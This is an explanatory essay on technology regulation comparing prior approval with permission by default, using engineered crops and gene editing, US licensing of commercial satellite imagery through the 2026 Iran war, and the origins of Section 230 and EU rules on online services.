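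Governments did object, and the application continued under the stricter directive that replaced the 1990 one. The EU's food safety authority gave a favorable opinion in 2005. In 2013 an EU court found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments voted against the corn and five voted for it, but under the weighted voting rules the 19 were too few to reject it. A 2017 vote was also inconclusive, and the corn stayed out of European fields. By then, American farmers had been planting it for more than a decade.

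### What farmers planted and what approval cost

American farmers began planting engineered crops on a large scale in 1996. Herbicide-tolerant varieties covered 17 percent of the country's soybean acreage in 1997 and 68 percent in 2001. By 2024 engineered varieties accounted for more than 90 percent of American corn, soybeans and cotton, according to USDA's surveys.

The EU has approved only a handful of engineered crops for growing. Farmers there still grow just one, an insect-resistant corn called MON810, approved in 1998. Most of it is grown in Spain, and at its peak in 2013 it covered about 1 percent of the EU's corn land. In 2010 the EU approved the Amflora potato, which the German company BASF had developed for industrial starch, about 13 years after the first application. BASF stopped selling it two years later.

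American approval could be slow too. By 2011 the USDA was taking about three years on average to decide a petition, and opponents sometimes sued after it granted one. In a 2011 survey for the industry group CropLife International, large companies reported that bringing a new engineered trait to market cost about $136 million over 13 years, including about $35 million for regulatory tests and approvals. These companies had an interest in lighter rules. Their figures also combine costs from several countries, because exported crops need approval abroad, so the survey doesn't separate how much each country's system added.

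A cost of that size matters most for minor crops. If a company earns $10 an acre each year from a new trait, it would recover $35 million of regulatory costs in about four months from 10 million acres of corn, but would need 175 years from 20,000 acres of a vegetable. This helps explain why most engineered acreage is in a few big crops. Exceptions include the virus-resistant papaya that university and government scientists developed for Hawaii, where growers began planting it in 1998 after a virus had devastated their orchards.

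### What the safety reviews found

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a National Academies review, compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten engineered food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten much less of it. It found no pattern of cancer, obesity, kidney disease or other illness that pointed to engineered food. Such broad trends could hide a small effect, but the review also examined animal studies and chemical analyses and found no substantiated evidence that the engineered foods on sale were riskier than conventional ones. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2010 after funding about 130 research projects.

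Europe's refusals therefore seem to have done little to protect consumers' health. Its planting rules also never kept engineered crops out of its food chain, because it imports large amounts of engineered soybeans to feed livestock.

The crops with a good record had all gone through some form of review, so this evidence doesn't show that review was unnecessary. Testing caught at least one danger. In the 1990s Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve them as animal feed. Tests showed that people with nut allergies would react to the new protein, and the company dropped the soybean before selling any. The law did not require that test for food, although the FDA's policy advised developers to check for allergens.

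Europe also gave up smaller benefits than some supporters claim. The 2016 committee compared American and European yields and found no sign that engineered traits had made American yields rise faster. Farmers gained in other ways, including lower losses to insects. William Hutchison and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2010 that insect-resistant corn had saved growers in three Midwestern states about $3.2 billion over 14 years. Most of that went to farmers who had not planted it, because the corn reduced the number of caterpillars across the whole region.

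The clearest harms have been agricultural and commercial. Many American farmers sprayed the same herbicide on tolerant crops year after year, and weeds evolved resistance to it, which the 2016 committee called a major problem. USDA's review was poorly suited to preventing this because it concentrated on whether the plant was a pest. Requiring review because a crop was genetically engineered is not ideal either, since breeders can produce herbicide-tolerant crops by other methods.

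In 2006 traces of an unapproved herbicide-tolerant rice, which Bayer had inherited from another company's field trials, turned up in the American harvest. Foreign buyers cut their orders and prices fell. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. Liability worked fairly well in this case, because the losses were financial and a genetic test could identify the product responsible. But some farmers must now pay to keep their crops separate from engineered ones, which was one reason a federal court let organic and conventional farmers challenge USDA's rules.

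### Distrust, trade and patents

The EU approved MON810 only two years after USDA cleared it, under the same directive that applied to other engineered crops, so the law alone cannot explain why so few got through. Public opinion also changed. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. Shipments of engineered soybeans began arriving from America that autumn. In 1999 several European governments said they would block new approvals until the EU tightened its rules, and the EU approved no engineered crop between late 1998 and 2004.

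Prior approval gave governments an easy way to act on that distrust, though it didn't create it. In the American system, opponents usually had to persuade a judge that an agency had broken the law.

Distrust could also stop a crop without a regulator blocking it. Monsanto sold an insect-resistant potato in the United States from the mid-1990s but abandoned it in 2001 after large food companies refused to buy it. In 2004 it shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat, largely because American growers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. BASF cited a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians when it announced in 2012 that it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to North Carolina. A looser European law might therefore have changed less than the American figures suggest.

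Other differences support the same conclusion. The available engineered traits suited soybeans and cotton, which European farmers grew much less than American farmers did. American inventors had been able to get full patents on plants since 1985, while European law excluded plant varieties from patents, so seed companies probably had more to gain in the United States. Each side also influenced the other through trade. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European freeze at the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

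### Gene editing unsettles both rules

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen spot, often without leaving foreign DNA in the plant. The edited plant can be identical to one that could arise naturally or through conventional breeding, which raised awkward questions about both triggers.

In May 2020 USDA exempted engineered plants that breeders could have produced conventionally, and new plants that combined a species, a trait and a biological mechanism it had already found safe. Environmental and farm groups sued, and on December 2, 2024, Judge James Donato struck down the whole rule. He faulted USDA's reasoning and did not find that the exempted plants were dangerous. USDA had said for years that it should also use its powers over harmful weeds to regulate engineered plants, then dropped the idea without addressing its own earlier reasons. It had also assumed that conventionally bred crops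 pose acceptable risks, ignoring a 2002 National Academies study that rejected that assumption. Donato accepted USDA's reasoning for the exemption based on earlier reviews, because the department had explained why it disagreed with the study.

The ruling applied only from its date, so it did not affect plants that companies had already introduced under the 2020 rule. By then USDA had exempted at least 99 plants.

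The court's decision may have loosened control over gene editing. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the USDA branch that reviews crops, went back to its pre-2020 rules. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), those rules depend largely on whether a developer used a plant pest, and many gene-edited crops can be made without one. The American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update* makes the same point and argues that the court misunderstood what the old rules covered. USDA asked for public comments on a new approach in May 2026 and planned to propose a rule in July, but missed that date, according to Bergeson & Campbell (2026). It is still deciding petitions under the old system. Bergeson's *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (2026) reports that USDA cleared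 the tree in August.

Europe at first took the stricter approach. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption for older mutation techniques did not cover methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. A plant with one small, precise edit therefore needed full approval, while a plant with many random mutations from radiation did not. In 2021 the European Commission concluded in a study that the law was not fit for purpose, partly because laboratories sometimes cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one.

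The EU changed the law on June 17, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law treats them like conventional plants. Developers must still ask an authority to confirm that a plant belongs there, but the authority checks the type and number of genetic changes without a full safety assessment. Category 2 covers other edited plants, which remain under the rules for genetically modified organisms, with some adaptations. Plants with genes from species they could not breed with, such as 1507, also still need full approval.

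Legislators excluded some traits from category 1 regardless of the edit's size. For example, they excluded herbicide tolerance because it can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying, and the production of known insecticides because these can harm pollinators. The new law therefore combines a process-based trigger with a test of the finished plant and its purpose. It also bans edited plants from organic farming, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). The European Commission (2026) says the new rules will apply from July 17, 2028, and the old ones will cover edited plants until then.

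### When either side could have chosen differently

The United States had its best chance to adopt a process-based rule between 1984 and 1986. The EPA had proposed one for engineered microbes but dropped it when the White House chose to rely on existing laws. In January 2001 the FDA proposed replacing voluntary consultation with a requirement that companies notify it at least 120 days before selling an engineered food, but it never finished the rule. In 2008 the USDA proposed reviewing engineered plants as possible weeds. It received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the plan in 2015. It proposed another rule in January 2017 and withdrew it that November, saying commenters feared it would hinder innovation.

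Europe could have relied on product laws from the start. The 1990 directive let other EU laws take over the approval of a product if they required a similar environmental assessment. The Commission proposed amending the directive in 1998, but distrust was high by the time governments and Parliament agreed on a replacement in 2001. The new directive kept genetic engineering itself as the trigger for review and limited each approval to ten years.

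The EU came close to exempting gene editing in January 2018, when Michal Bobek, the adviser to the Court of Justice on the case, recommended exempting new mutation techniques that did not use recombinant DNA. Six months later, the judges ruled against the exemption. By the time the new law applies, European breeders will have worked under that ruling for ten years.

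## Does licensing survive foreign competition? Commercial satellite imaging

A government that refuses an engineered crop can keep it out of its own fields, but it gains less by barring a company from selling satellite images, because a foreign company may photograph the same place and sell to the same buyer. The United States has required licenses for private imaging satellites since 1984. As foreign suppliers have multiplied, it has kept the license but dropped most of the conditions it used to attach.

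### Why space began with prior approval

When diplomats negotiated the Outer Space Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States wanted room for private companies. They compromised in Article VI of the 1967 treaty, which lets companies operate in space if their governments authorize and continually supervise them. *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) rule that now governs American imaging satellites, cites this duty as the legal background to the agency's licenses. Each government decides how strict to be, so it can make its licenses very easy to get, but it can't return to permission by default without breaking the treaty.

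The other reason was secrecy. American spy satellites returned their first photographs in 1960, but the government did not officially admit taking such pictures until 1978. Landsat, the civilian program NASA began in 1972, took much less detailed pictures.

The sharpness of a satellite picture is called its spatial resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, a 2002 report to Congress, defines it as the smallest dimension an object can have and still be distinguishable from other objects. A car, which covers about 8 square meters, is a useful test:

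- At 10 meters, each dot in the picture covers 100 square meters, so the car disappears. Runways and large factories are visible.
- At 1 meter, the car is about 8 dots. An analyst can count vehicles and tell an airliner from a fighter.
- At 30 centimeters, the car is about 90 dots. An analyst can usually tell it from a pickup truck.

Military value also depends on how often a satellite returns to the same place and whether it can take images at night and through clouds, as imaging radar can but ordinary cameras cannot.

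### Does a country have to agree to be photographed?

The first dispute was over whether a country should have a say in the sale of satellite images of its territory. In the 1970s Argentina, Brazil and other developing countries worried that foreign mining and oil companies would learn more about their resources than their own governments knew. In the United Nations committee on outer space, they argued that nobody should pass on such images without the consent of the country shown. France and the Soviet Union backed a version of this rule in 1974. The United States, which was distributing Landsat images to anyone who wanted them, opposed it.

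A consent rule would have been an unusual form of prior approval, letting each of up to 150 or so governments block sales of images of its own territory. The Soviet Union and several of its allies adopted such a rule among themselves in 1978, agreeing not to pass on images of each other's territory sharper than 50 meters without permission.

The wider dispute ended in December 1986, when the UN General Assembly adopted 15 principles on remote sensing without a vote. A photographed country gained the right to obtain images of its territory at reasonable cost and to ask for consultations, but no veto. The principles are not binding, but American rules include a similar right of access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) requires every licensee to offer a government, on request and on reasonable terms, the images it has collected of that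 government's territory, unless the law or the license forbids it.

Countries' interests had shifted during the negotiations. France approved its own imaging satellite, SPOT, in 1978 and launched it in February 1986, so it had pictures to sell by the time of the vote. Brazil had been receiving Landsat data at its own ground station since 1973. The consent rule probably had its best chance in the mid-1970s, before other countries had their own satellites. But it would have meant little then without the United States, the main distributor and the main opponent.

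### The American license from 1984 to 2006

Congress passed the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984 mainly to transfer Landsat to a private company. The act also required a license for any private imaging satellite and made operators sell to all customers on the same terms. According to NOAA, no private system existed by 1992. That year, the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act repealed the earlier law and returned Landsat to the government. It kept the license requirement but let private operators choose their customers, and gave the Department of Commerce 120 days to decide on an application.

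By 1992 American companies had foreign rivals. France's SPOT had sold images at 10-meter resolution since 1986, and the United States dropped its own 10-meter limit on civilian satellites in 1988. In 1992 Russia, short of money, began selling 2-meter images from its military satellites. American aerospace firms were losing defense contracts as the Cold War ended, and they asked for permission to sell 1-meter images.

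In March 1994, President Clinton directed officials, in Presidential Decision Directive 23 (PDD-23), to look favorably on a proposed satellite if equivalent images were already on the world market or someone planned to offer them. In return, companies had to accept what became known as shutter control. If the secretary of defense or the secretary of state decided that images threatened national security or foreign policy, the Department of Commerce could order a licensee to limit what it collected or sold. In April 1994, Lockheed received a license for Ikonos, a satellite with 1-meter resolution that reached orbit in 1999.

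In 1996, Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from other commercial sources. NOAA set the limit at 2 meters and kept it there until 2020, when it changed the limit to 40 centimeters, although the European company Airbus had been selling half-meter images since 2012. Even when a statute ties a restriction to foreign availability, the restriction can stay in place for years after the market has changed, because an official has to decide that it has.

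NOAA wrote shutter control into its regulations in 2000 and kept it when it revised them in 2006. Officials from several departments settled the other license conditions among themselves, and an applicant learned them only when the license arrived. The conditions were permanent and could restrict resolution, imaging at night, and where a company sent its data. In NOAA's view, this arrangement worked at first because American companies were often the only source of such pictures.

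Officials also had an easier way to control images than shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to Ikonos's pictures of the area. The Congressional Research Service thought this avoided a likely court challenge, since an order to withhold images might have raised questions about freedom of the press. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, points out that only one commercial satellite could then photograph Afghanistan at high resolution. Buying up the supply would be much harder with dozens of sellers.

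### How the 2020 rule works

In 2006, NOAA counted 25 American licenses and roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licenses, and more than 250 additional foreign systems had started operating or were planned. More than 40 other countries had imaging satellites.

NOAA concluded that restricting an American company no longer protected a secret if a foreign company sold the same picture. It also concluded that the restriction could create a foreign competitor, by leaving a gap in the market or by pushing American firms to set up abroad. For example, American licensees could not take radar images sharper than 50 centimeters, while some foreign companies were selling them at 24. NOAA argued that even if it allowed 24, American companies could only catch up, and a foreign company could move ahead again.

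Under the new rule, the Department of Commerce classifies a satellite by whether a buyer can get the same data elsewhere, rather than by how dangerous the satellite is. Within seven days of receiving a complete application, it consults the defense and state departments and puts the satellite in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who else offers equivalent data | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside American licensing, such as a foreign company | The basic conditions for all licenses, including the limit on images of Israel; no shutter control |
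| 2 | Only other American licensees | Basic conditions, plus shutter control and limits on photographing other objects in orbit |
| 3 | Nobody | Tier 2 conditions, plus any temporary restrictions that the defense or state department requests |

To count as equivalent, the data must be a market substitute, so officials compare sharpness, how often the satellite can photograph a place, the colors it records and the time of day it passes over. Free images count too, so the pictures that the European Space Agency gives away from its Sentinel satellites can put an American competitor in Tier 1.

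Suppose foreign companies sell radar images at 24-centimeter resolution and an American company wants to offer them at 30. If nothing else about its images is unusual, it belongs in Tier 1. A company that offers 20 centimeters, which one American rival already sells, goes into Tier 2, and a company that offers 16, which nobody sells, goes into Tier 3. If a foreign company then starts selling at 20 centimeters and the Department of Commerce recognizes that the data have become available, the Tier 2 company can move to Tier 1. It would then no longer have to obey shutter-control orders. Officials can't move a satellite to a stricter tier unless its owner asks to change the license, and they can't add conditions of their own to a license after granting it.

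For Tier 3, the defense and state departments have 21 days to propose temporary restrictions. A restriction lasts up to a year, starting roughly when the satellite produces its first usable images. The department that proposed it can ask for two one-year extensions but must justify each one. After three years, only a personal request from the secretary of defense or the secretary of state can extend it. The government is supposed to use this time to learn how to protect itself, for example by changing how it hides equipment, before the technology spreads abroad.

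The Department of Commerce has 60 days to decide on the license, half the earlier limit. It must presume that the applicant will obey the rules unless it has "specific, credible evidence to the contrary". If it misses the deadline, the applicant can ask for the license, and the department must grant it within three days unless it has such evidence or both sides agree to more time.

Most of the burden of proof has therefore shifted to the government. The main exception is the first year in Tier 3, when Commerce has to accept the Defense or State Department's judgment that the risk is serious and that the restriction it proposes would work. Commerce can check whether the restriction is legal and take a disagreement to a higher level, but the department that wants the restriction largely judges its own evidence.

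### What expired in 2023

When the first Tier 3 restrictions reached their three-year limit on July 19, 2023, NOAA removed 39 of them. Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* reports that the agency lifted all the temporary restrictions on X-band radar, a common type. It also reduced restrictions on certain imaging modes to less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface. Umbra, an American radar company whose satellites could take 16-centimeter images, had been allowed to sell the sharpest ones only to the US government. It could now sell them to other customers as well.

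Twenty-three companies held Tier 3 licenses in early 2023, a large number for a category meant for satellites whose data nobody else can match. This suggests that many American companies were still ahead of foreign ones in some respect, though possibly a narrow one, such as how quickly a satellite could return to a target. Foreign availability therefore can't explain why these restrictions ended. They ended because they had an expiry date and the Defense Department did not make the case for keeping them. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense that this showed "a healthy process".

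This resembles what Thierer wants for technology laws generally, which is that they lapse unless someone defends them. Expiry worked here partly because the restriction applied to a known list of companies, and the agencies that might want to keep it knew the expiry date in advance.

### Images of a war in 2026

The war with Iran tested what was left of the licensing system. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. In the first days, news organizations used commercial satellite images to show damage to the bases and to a school where a strike killed 175 people. Many of those images came from Planet Labs, a California company with more than 200 satellites that photograph most of the world's land about once a day.

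Planet then restricted its images in stages. On March 6 it announced a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf region, and on March 11 it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. It said it had made these decisions itself after talking to experts inside and outside government. On April 4 it told customers it would withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely, going back to March 9, because the American government had asked all imaging companies to do so voluntarily. It would still release some pictures case by case. Its larger competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, also limited access, but told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was following its own longstanding policy (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

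Planet began restoring images in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In November, a *New York Times* opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs described access as only partly restored. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarizes the piece, reports that the restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

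According to CJR, the government has never formally used its power to order shutter control. Officials have not explained why, but the 2020 rule suggests some reasons. The rule would have limited an order to companies in Tiers 2 and 3 and required it to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, while a request had neither limit.

Companies could have refused the request, but the government is their largest customer, and Planet's defense and intelligence work grew more than 50 percent in 2025. That dependence let officials regain much of the control they had given up in the license, without the procedure that came with it. The legal scholar Raoul Cardellini Leipertz argues in the Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026) that governments should set such limits through licenses or formal orders, because a company's judgment is a poor basis for decisions that affect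 a war. Formal orders would at least give journalists a specific decision to challenge.

Little evidence shows that the restrictions protected anyone. CJR found no sign that Iran had used images from American companies, although administration officials and members of Congress suspected it had. Iran had its own satellite data and had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying images to Iran, and in September SatNews reported that Russian images were helping Iran choose American targets. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped selling, competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the same places.

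Journalists had more trouble replacing what they lost. *Washington Post* reporters identified 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites partly from pictures Iran had released, which they checked against older Planet images and less sharp European ones. Other reporters bought single images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars. One *Post* reporter said that recent Planet pictures would have allowed a more precise analysis.

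The journalists' difficulties show that foreign images are only a partial substitute. If a missile launcher stays in one place for two days, a satellite system that photographs the site every day will catch it in clear weather, while one that returns every eight days has about a one-in-four chance. Losing the daily pictures could badly hurt a country with no satellites or friendly suppliers. Iran had its own satellites and friendly suppliers, so the restrictions probably hurt independent observers more than they hurt Iran.

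A short delay is easier to defend than an indefinite one. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that two weeks was enough to solve the targeting problem. He suspected that embarrassment explained the rest of the delay.

Congress has moved toward formalizing the restriction. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would enforce limits on the "sensitive imagery" that companies under government contract could release to the public. Companies would become subject to the limits by taking a contract, much as institutions become subject to NIH's guidelines by taking its money. Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* concludes that the bill would end companies' freedom to regulate themselves. The 2020 licensing rule, which was still in force in August, covers far more companies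 than the bill would but restricts most of them less.

### Cause or justification?

NOAA attributes the 2020 loosening to foreign competition, but the timing only partly supports this. In May 2019, when most of the same foreign satellites were already operating, the Commerce Department proposed a stricter rule that would have sorted satellites by risk. Companies complained that almost all satellites would land in the high-risk group. Several of the 27 comments on the proposal, along with the department's own advisory committee, suggested the availability test, which the department adopted a year later. President Trump had also ordered agencies in 2018 to reduce regulatory burdens on commercial space. Foreign competition was present throughout, and the main change between the two versions was pressure from industry.

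The government has also loosened limits that foreign companies had not surpassed. In June 2014 the Department of Commerce agreed to let American companies sell ordinary camera images as sharp as 25 centimeters, when no foreign satellite company was selling any much sharper than half a meter. The restrictions that expired in 2023 covered data that, by definition, nobody else had offered when NOAA imposed them. In these cases the aim was to keep American companies ahead of foreign competitors. The Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership* quotes a White House official who hoped the United States would remain the "flag of choice" for space businesses.

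NOAA's figures also cast doubt on the claim that strict licensing was driving the industry away. The agency issued about 25 licenses in the 14 years before 2006 and well over 100 in the 14 years after, when the strict rules were in force. Some of that growth came from cheaper satellites and launches. Critics of licensing have a stronger case with radar, where foreign companies were selling sharper images than American companies could. But radar satellites are more complex and expensive, so licensing may not explain the whole gap.

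Foreign availability had the clearest effect in 1994. French and Russian images were already on sale, so refusing 1-meter licenses would have handed a new market to foreign companies, and the directive used foreign supply as a reason to approve. By 2020 foreign availability was mainly a justification for a change that the administration and the industry already wanted, though a strong one, because it undercut the Pentagon's usual reason for requesting restrictions. The events of 2026 suggest that officials didn't fully believe foreign images made American restrictions pointless. If they had, they would have had little reason to ask Planet to withhold its images, unless they had some aim other than denying them to Iran.

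Conditions in the industry were otherwise good for licensing. There were few companies, their satellites were easy to track, and they wanted to keep the government's business. Carpenter and Ezell list similar conditions for workable approval. The American government could still enforce its licenses against American companies, but it could no longer use them to decide what a determined foreign government could see.

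### What suppliers could have agreed

An agreement among the countries with imaging satellites might have preserved more of that ability. There was a precedent in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The French company that sold SPOT images stopped supplying pictures of the area, and the American-led coalition moved a large force across the desert without commercial images revealing it. Very few organizations sold such pictures at the time, and the main ones were based in countries on the same side.

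The best opportunity for a formal agreement was in the 1990s, when the main suppliers of sharp images were the United States, France and Russia, with India and Israel close behind. They could have agreed on a common delay in releasing images during armed conflicts, or on a limit to the sharpness of images sold publicly. A permanent limit on sharpness would have been harder to keep. Russia was selling 2-meter images because it needed the money, and India launched a 1-meter satellite in 2001. Any country that stayed out could have sold whatever the members withheld.

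Allies separately took some steps toward common controls. Canada agreed with the United States in 2000 to control its commercial imaging satellites and passed its own licensing law in 2005. Germany followed with a law on sensitive satellite data in 2007. So allies could have agreed on a common delay in releasing images during a crisis, and it might have lasted as long as they supplied most of the market.

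A supplier agreement would not have lasted in any useful form until the Iran war. By then China and Russia had capable satellites and reasons to help Iran, and such agreements are weakest when the suppliers are on opposite sides. The remaining members could have stopped Airbus from selling pictures of the Gulf, but this would mainly have cut off news organizations and aid groups, while Iran would still have had its Chinese and Russian sources.

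## Who chose the default for social media?

Officials in Washington and Brussels decided that online services should not need permission before the major social media platforms existed. They made that decision between 1995 and 2000, while arguing about libel on message boards, pornography and online shopping. Facebook opened in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Twitter in 2006. The United States took the opposite approach to private imaging satellites, requiring licenses before any company had such a satellite.

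### The Prodigy ruling

In the mid-1990s many Americans went online through a few commercial services, such as America Online (AOL), CompuServe and Prodigy, whose subscribers could post messages for each other. Nobody was sure who was responsible for a libelous post. Libel law holds a newspaper responsible for everything it prints, but a bookseller only for material the seller knows, or has reason to know, is defamatory. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe like a bookseller because it had no more editorial control over the publication in question than a library or newsstand would (quoted by the Digital Media Law Project).

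In October 1994 an unknown person accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage firm, of fraud on Prodigy's "Money Talk" board. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, used software to scan posts for offensive language, and contracted with "board leaders" who could delete messages. In the New York Supreme Court's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain ruled that this control made Prodigy a publisher, with more liability than a service that moderated nothing. He doubted that every service would stop moderating, since customers might pay extra for a supervised one. He also noted that Congress was considering a law that might override his ruling.

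Prodigy argued that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. At 30 seconds a message, about 63 people working eight-hour shifts could have read them all. By 2013 Twitter's users were posting about 500 million messages a day, which would have taken more than 500,000 readers. The main difficulty, though, was judging the messages, because a board leader had no way of knowing whether a brokerage was crooked. The founders of the brokerage in this case pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 1999, so a service afraid of lawsuits would have deleted a useful warning to investors.

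Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit in late October 1995, according to *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995). By then Congress was well on its way to overturning the ruling.

### Section 230 and the Supreme Court

Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, thought Judge Ain had punished Prodigy for trying to moderate its message boards. They wrote an amendment to protect services that moderate, and the House adopted it by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995. It became law in February 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

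Section 230 protects online services in two main ways. Courts may not treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of what someone else has posted, and a service is not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. People can still sue the author of a post, and prosecutors can still charge a service with federal crimes.

The same act treated indecency much more harshly, threatening up to two years in prison for anyone who knowingly sent or displayed "indecent" or "patently offensive" material to minors online. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down most of this in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) and explained why the internet was unlike radio and television, whose stations need federal licenses. The Court had allowed tighter control of broadcasters in earlier cases because the government had always regulated them, frequencies were scarce, and programs entered the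 home uninvited. It found none of these conditions online. About 40 million people were using the internet, anyone could publish on it cheaply, and the trial court had found that users seldom came across content by accident.

The last of those findings no longer holds up well, because modern feeds play videos that users didn't ask for. But the legal obstacle to regulating these feeds has not weakened. In 2024, in a case about Florida and Texas laws, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts for its main feed as protected expression.

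### The White House and the Fourth Circuit

On July 1, 1997, five days after *Reno*, the Clinton White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The administration wanted private companies to lead and governments to avoid "undue restrictions". It feared that other governments would impose rules such as licensing requirements for service providers, and it hoped to prevent them. It also warned against assuming that sixty years of telephone and broadcasting rules would fit the internet. Ira Magaziner, the adviser who directed the work, described it as a commitment by government not to act, according to the law-firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

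The president directed agency heads to follow the framework's principles, which did not bind Congress. The administration also promoted them abroad. In a joint statement with the United States (White House, 1998), Australia agreed that any necessary rules should be "light touch". In 2025, Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts.

That November a federal appeals court decided how far Section 230 reached. The case began in April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, when someone posted a fake advertisement on AOL for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. The advertisement gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had no connection to it. Zeran complained to AOL the same day, but more fake advertisements followed, and within five days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He couldn't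 change the number because he ran his business on it.

Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL only from the kind of liability a newspaper faces, and that once he had complained, AOL was liable like a bookseller who knows what he is selling. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). It reasoned that under his rule, a service would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it. Since the service could be sued for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, it would remove whatever anyone complained about, and people could silence their critics just by complaining.

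Zeran therefore had a claim only against the author, whom he never sued. In FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a critic objects that Congress wrote Section 230 to encourage services to screen material, but the court gave it a broader aim of promoting free speech. Other courts consistently followed the ruling, according to Carome, Jain and Coleman (2010), two of whom had represented AOL in the case.

Judges might have given online services some protection without Congress. A few years after Ain's ruling, a higher New York court cleared Prodigy in another libel case without relying on Section 230. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the judges compared blaming Prodigy to blaming Xerox for libels that people copy on its machines. Section 230 probably went further than judges would have by protecting services even after someone had told them about a harmful post.

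### Europe forbids the license

The clearest rejection of licensing came in June 2000, in Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000). It forbids member states to make an online service obtain "prior authorisation", or meet any requirement with the same effect, before it starts. The ban does not cover licenses for telecommunications networks or licenses that do not specifically target online services, so a company that sells medicines online may still need a pharmacy license.

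The directive's liability rules differed from *Zeran*. A service that stored users' posts was not responsible for illegal ones it did not know about, but it lost that protection if it learned of one and failed to act promptly. Governments could not require services to monitor everything. In 2022 the EU moved the liability rules into a new law, the Digital Services Act, and left Article 4 in force.

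### Permission and liability

People often credit or blame Section 230 for the fact that anyone can open a social network, but that confuses two separate questions.

| Decision | Effect on who may open a service | Effect on liability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prodigy ruling, 1995 | None | A service that moderates is liable like a newspaper |
| Section 230, 1996 | None | Bars most lawsuits over users' posts |
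| *Reno*, 1997 | Rejects the argument for broadcast-style control | Removes criminal penalties for indecent material |
| White House framework, 1997 | Opposes licensing at home and abroad | Favors a minimal and predictable legal environment |
| *Zeran*, 1997 | None | Extends the Section 230 shield to posts a service knows about |
| EU directive, 2000 | Forbids national licensing | Keeps liability for known illegal posts |

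Americans can start a social network without a license because no statute requires one. Repealing Section 230 would expose them to a greater risk of lawsuits, but they still wouldn't need permission. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission chose not to apply its telephone rules to computer services sold over phone lines, and Prodigy and its rivals grew under that decision.

A statute that required social media platforms to get a federal license would face a First Amendment challenge. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia town's rule that nobody could hand out literature without the city manager's written permission. A license that depended on what a platform's users said would probably fail for the same reason. A license that depended on something neutral, such as data security, might survive, but Congress has never passed such a requirement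 for courts to consider.

Social media is a poor test of Thierer's argument because Section 230 removed much of the liability he relies on to correct harms. The problems of social media do not by themselves show that permission by default would have failed under ordinary liability.

### Was it a choice?

Officials clearly meant to let online services operate without prior approval. They discussed licensing explicitly, and Europe prohibited it. This supports Thierer's view that deliberate policy made the American internet permissive.

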